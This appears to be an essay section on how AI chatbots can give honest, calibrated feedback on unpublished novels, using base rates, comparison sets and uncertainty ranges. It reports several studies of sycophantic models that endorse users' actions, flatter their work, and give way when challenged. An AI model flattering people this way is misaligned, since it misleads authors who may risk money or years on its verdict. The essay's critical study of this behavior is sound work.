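Even a base rate counted from data has errors. The researchers could match only about 12% of launches to a company in their funding database and treated the rest as failures, so the true rate is probably higher. The measured rate also changed with the market, falling from 1.29% for launches in 2020 to 0.50% for those in 2022. And it measures fundraising rather than sales, while a profitable app with one developer may never need investors.

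For books, agents' published figures give base rates for requests and offers, but an author who wants to forecast sales may have to collect the cases. Suppose an author finds sales figures for thirty comparable debuts, one of which sold 10,000 copies within two years. The base rate is 3.3%, but with so few books the 95% range runs from about 0.1% to 17%. If evidence in the manuscript's favor has a likelihood ratio of 4, its chance of selling that many copies rises to 12%, with a range from about 0.3% to 45%. All thirty books were published, so the 12% assumes that the manuscript is published too. If the chance of publication were 1%, the overall chance would be 0.12%.

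The likelihood ratio of 4 needs a source as well. An author could measure it by asking the model about older books whose sales are known, then comparing how often it approves of the successes and the failures. But the model may recognize the successful books and praise them because it knows how they sold. To limit the same problem, Chen and colleagues asked models to identify the founders and removed anyone the models named correctly at least twice. An author can likewise remove titles and names, ask the model which book each extract comes from, and discard any books it recognizes. This will probably remove more bestsellers than failures, so the author needs to start with plenty of moderately successful books.

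## Telling the author where the work stands

An author who asks a chatbot about their novel usually wants a short answer rather than a table of odds. But if the answer leaves out what the model compared the novel with, the author can only guess what the answer means.

Suppose a writing group has kept the opening chapters of twenty unpublished first mysteries, with a record of how each one did with literary agents. One member has just finished her own first novel, also a mystery, and asks a model how good it is. If she sends only her chapters, she might get this reply:

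> This is a gripping, atmospheric debut with a distinctive voice. I'd give it 8.5 out of 10. With a little work on the pacing, it could stand out to agents.

If she also sends the group's twenty openings, the model can compare hers with each of them and reply:

> I compared your first three chapters with the openings of the twenty unpublished mysteries from your group, and I preferred yours to twelve of them. Your novel probably isn't among the weakest of its kind, but I can't tell whether it's average or close to the best. The nearest matches are *Low Water*, which got two requests from agents but no offer, and *The Salt Ledger*, which got no requests. Your dialogue is better than either book's, but both reveal the crime in the first chapter, and yours waits until the third. I haven't compared the endings. A request from an agent would raise my estimate, while a few rejections wouldn't lower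 it much. I can also suggest revisions to the opening if you'd like.

The second reply is less fun to read, but she can check most of it. She can read *Low Water* and decide whether its dialogue is worse than hers. The first reply suggests that better pacing would win over agents, but gives no evidence that pacing is what holds back novels like hers.

### From twelve wins to a range

The novel won twelve of twenty comparisons, but twenty is too few to place it firmly at the 60th percentile. Even if the twenty books were a random sample of first mysteries and the model never made a mistake, the 95% range would run from about the 36th percentile to the 81st.

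The model's mistakes widen the range further. Suppose each of its preferences has a 70% chance of being right. A novel that is better than a share *q* of the class will then win this share of its comparisons:

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

A win rate of 36% gives a *q* of 0.15. A win rate of 81% gives a *q* above 1, which is impossible, so the data don't give an upper limit. The novel could be anywhere above the bottom 15% of first mysteries, so the reply says only that it probably isn't among the weakest. Sixty wins out of a hundred would place it roughly in the top half. The calculation is crude because a model makes fewer mistakes when one book is much better than the other, but it shows how misleading "60th percentile" would be.

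The range also applies only to novels like the group's. If the members are more experienced than most people who write to agents, an average novel in the group could be a good one by the agents' standards. The reply therefore names the group instead of referring to "unpublished novels" in general.

### What would change the estimate

The reply's remark about rejections comes from a similar calculation. In the week Kellogg described, Bransford asked to see 1.2% of the manuscripts authors pitched to him. If every agent were that selective, a typical novel would get no requests from three agents 96% of the time. A novel strong enough to interest one agent in ten would still get none 73% of the time, so three rejections hardly distinguish the two.

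Twenty rejections are better evidence. The typical novel would get them 78% of the time and the stronger one 12% of the time, so they are about 6.4 times as likely for the typical novel. This assumes that agents decide independently. If the author sent all twenty agents the same poor query letter, the rejections may be weak evidence about the novel.

Stating in advance what would change the estimate also helps when the author objects to it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had a simulated user repeatedly challenge GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. With no special instructions, the model ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%. An author's disappointment isn't evidence about the novel, so it shouldn't raise the estimate. But if she points out that the model confused two characters,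 the model should redo the comparisons.

The same instructions reduced the model's favoritism toward the user's own work but did not eliminate it. Naveed and Fain compared feedback on the same text with and without the user's remark "I wrote" it. When one response was more positive than the other, the remark had been included 79.5% of the time for the ordinary model and 64.4% with the accuracy instructions. If the remark had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

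### Keeping the advice apart

A model's suggestions for revision are separate from its verdict on the novel's quality. The author could fix every problem the model lists and still have an average novel, because other authors revise too, and a strong novel can still need a lot of work. If the model mixes its suggestions with its verdict, as the first reply does, the author may take a short list of fixes to mean that success is close.

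A grade may also stop people from learning from advice. In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler (1988) gave Israeli schoolchildren written comments on their work, grades, or both. Children who got only comments generally did better afterward and stayed more interested. Adding a grade to the comments removed most of the benefit. This result is a reason to let an author read the suggestions without the ranking, though novelists who asked for a verdict may respond differently from schoolchildren doing set tasks.

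### With no comparison set, or an unclear one

Most people who ask about a novel won't have twenty others to send. The model can then say something like this:

> I can tell you which scenes held my attention and where I got lost. I have no other unpublished mysteries to compare yours with, so I can't say how good it is for an unpublished mystery. If you know of a few and can tell me how they did with agents, I can compare yours with them.

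The model's training data may include many published mysteries, but those are the wrong reference class for a manuscript that no agent has read. The model can still give a base rate for requests from agents if it names the source. It shouldn't add a rough mark out of ten, because the author may remember the mark and forget the warning.

Sometimes the model can make several comparisons, but it's unclear which ones matter to the user. Someone who asks "Is this ready to send to agents?" has already named the reference class. "What do you think of my novel?" could come from a person about to approach agents, a student who wants to know how the novel compares with others on the course, or someone who only hopes the second draft is better than the first. The model should ask which comparison the user wants if the answer would change its verdict. It doesn't need to ask if the user has only asked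 for help with a confusing chapter.

### How people take agreement and criticism

The best-known experiments on agreeable chatbots concern personal conflicts, so their bearing on feedback about work is indirect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. People endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models apparently did so in about 87%. (The researchers call this "48% more", but their chart seems to show a difference in percentage points.)

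In their largest test of a live conversation, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. Afterward, those who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they trusted the agreeable model more, rated its answers as better, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

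The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left that group out partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. An author could likewise mistake "your novel resembles *Low Water*" for approval, so the reply also mentions that *Low Water* got no offer.

In another of their experiments, 804 people read replies about conflicts described to them, and a warm, informal style made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. If this also holds for feedback on writing, a model can give a low verdict kindly without the author missing the point.

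Hall and Hart (2026), in *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, added a third, ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. The blogger Jason Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with one of the three chatbots. Those with the agreeable chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the critical one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one. Lee notes that the experiment didn't test whether anyone made a better decision afterwards.

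People may choose agreeable chatbots for reasons other than the quality of their advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants talked to agreeable, neutral and critical models without knowing which was which, then picked one to continue with. Most picked the agreeable one because it made them feel understood. But constant approval can become worthless as feedback. In posts from *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users no longer knew which of ChatGPT's answers to believe because it would approve of anything, while others valued the support.

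Naveed and Fain came closer to testing feedback on work. They asked 198 people to write two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and to revise each after at least two rounds of feedback from a version of GPT-5.4-mini. Another model graded the drafts from 0 to 5. Grades rose by an average of 0.34 points with the version that put accuracy first and 0.24 with the most flattering version, but the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly.

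This doesn't show that flattering feedback is just as useful. The differences in final quality were uncertain by about 0.15 points in either direction, which is half the average improvement of 0.30, so the study could have missed a difference that large. A short complaint also has less room to improve than a novel.

In a separate study by Naveed and Fain, 200 people talked with a language model about policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. They were less satisfied with the version told to put accuracy first than with the most flattering one, and rated it lower for respect (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47). The instructions affected the model's manner as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

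### Ranking and motivation

Feedback doesn't reliably help people improve. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 effects from earlier research. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Kluger and DeNisi argue that this is because feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. Both praise and comparison with other people can do this.

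Feedback that told people how they had changed since earlier attempts had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.28 for feedback that didn't. Feedback that included praise had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback without it. These averages come from different studies, which also varied in other ways, so the type of feedback may not explain all of the difference.

Comparison with others can also increase effort. *The Importance of Relative Performance Feedback Information* (Azmat and Iriberri, 2010) studied a high school that for one year told students how far they were above or below the class average. Grades rose by about 5%, among both weak and strong students, and the effect disappeared when the school stopped telling them.

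In *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, Rogers and Feller (2016) found that comparison with outstanding work had the opposite effect. They studied an online course whose 5,740 students graded one another's essays. Students who happened to grade excellent essays were more likely to quit the course, apparently because they concluded they could never write so well.

This is a reason for the model to cite the nearest comparisons to a first novelist's book and leave out the prizewinners. *Low Water* is only slightly better or worse than her book, so she can see what a small improvement would look like. The model still needs strong anchor works to place her novel, but it doesn't have to describe them all in its reply.

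### When to encourage and when to be blunt

A ranking against novels that are ready for agents may not help someone who has been writing for three months. Almost any beginner would rank near the bottom, and might stay there through a year of real improvement. It's more useful to compare the beginner's new work with their earlier work. The model can read an old chapter and a new one in both orders and say which is better and why. It's better not to tell the model which one is the revision, because that label alone lowered GPT-4.1's score for one piece of creative writing.

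Other people don't want a ranking at all. A woman writing down her childhood for her grandchildren may want to know whether a story is clear, and not care how it compares with published memoirs. The model can tell her whether the story is clear without ranking the memoir. Saying that the memoir is good enough to publish would also rank it, and probably too high.

The case for a blunt answer is much stronger when the user is about to spend money or years on the work, because the user bears the loss if the answer is too flattering. Suppose an author is considering giving up a $40,000 salary for a year to finish a novel, hoping for a $60,000 advance. Financially, this makes sense only if the chance of getting the advance is above two thirds. If the estimate from the available base rates is 5%, the expected return is $3,000. The author may have other good reasons to take the year off, but needs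 to know that figure before resigning.

The same applies if the grandmother later asks whether to pay a company $8,000 to publish her memoir. Her earlier wish not to have the work ranked doesn't mean she wants to decide without knowing how such books usually sell.

A model that hasn't compared a novel with anything has no better grounds for a harsh verdict like "this won't sell" than for "agents will love it". An author who believes the harsh verdict could abandon a good book. The candid answer is "I don't know", along with the base rate and how much the author could lose.

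### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks for a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It also asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which would rule out praising a novel just to spare the author's feelings.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company has revised repeatedly since 2024 and calls an evolving document in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The February 2025 version, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, includes rules titled "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty". Under that version, the model should give constructive criticism when a user wants a critique of their work.

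Neither version requires a model to name a comparison set when it judges a work. A model could follow both and still give the mystery 8.5 out of 10, as long as that was its honest opinion and it admitted some doubt. The developers could fix this with a short rule that a model must say what it compared a work with when it ranks it. They may have little commercial reason to add one. Cheng and colleagues argue that people tend to return to models that agree with them.
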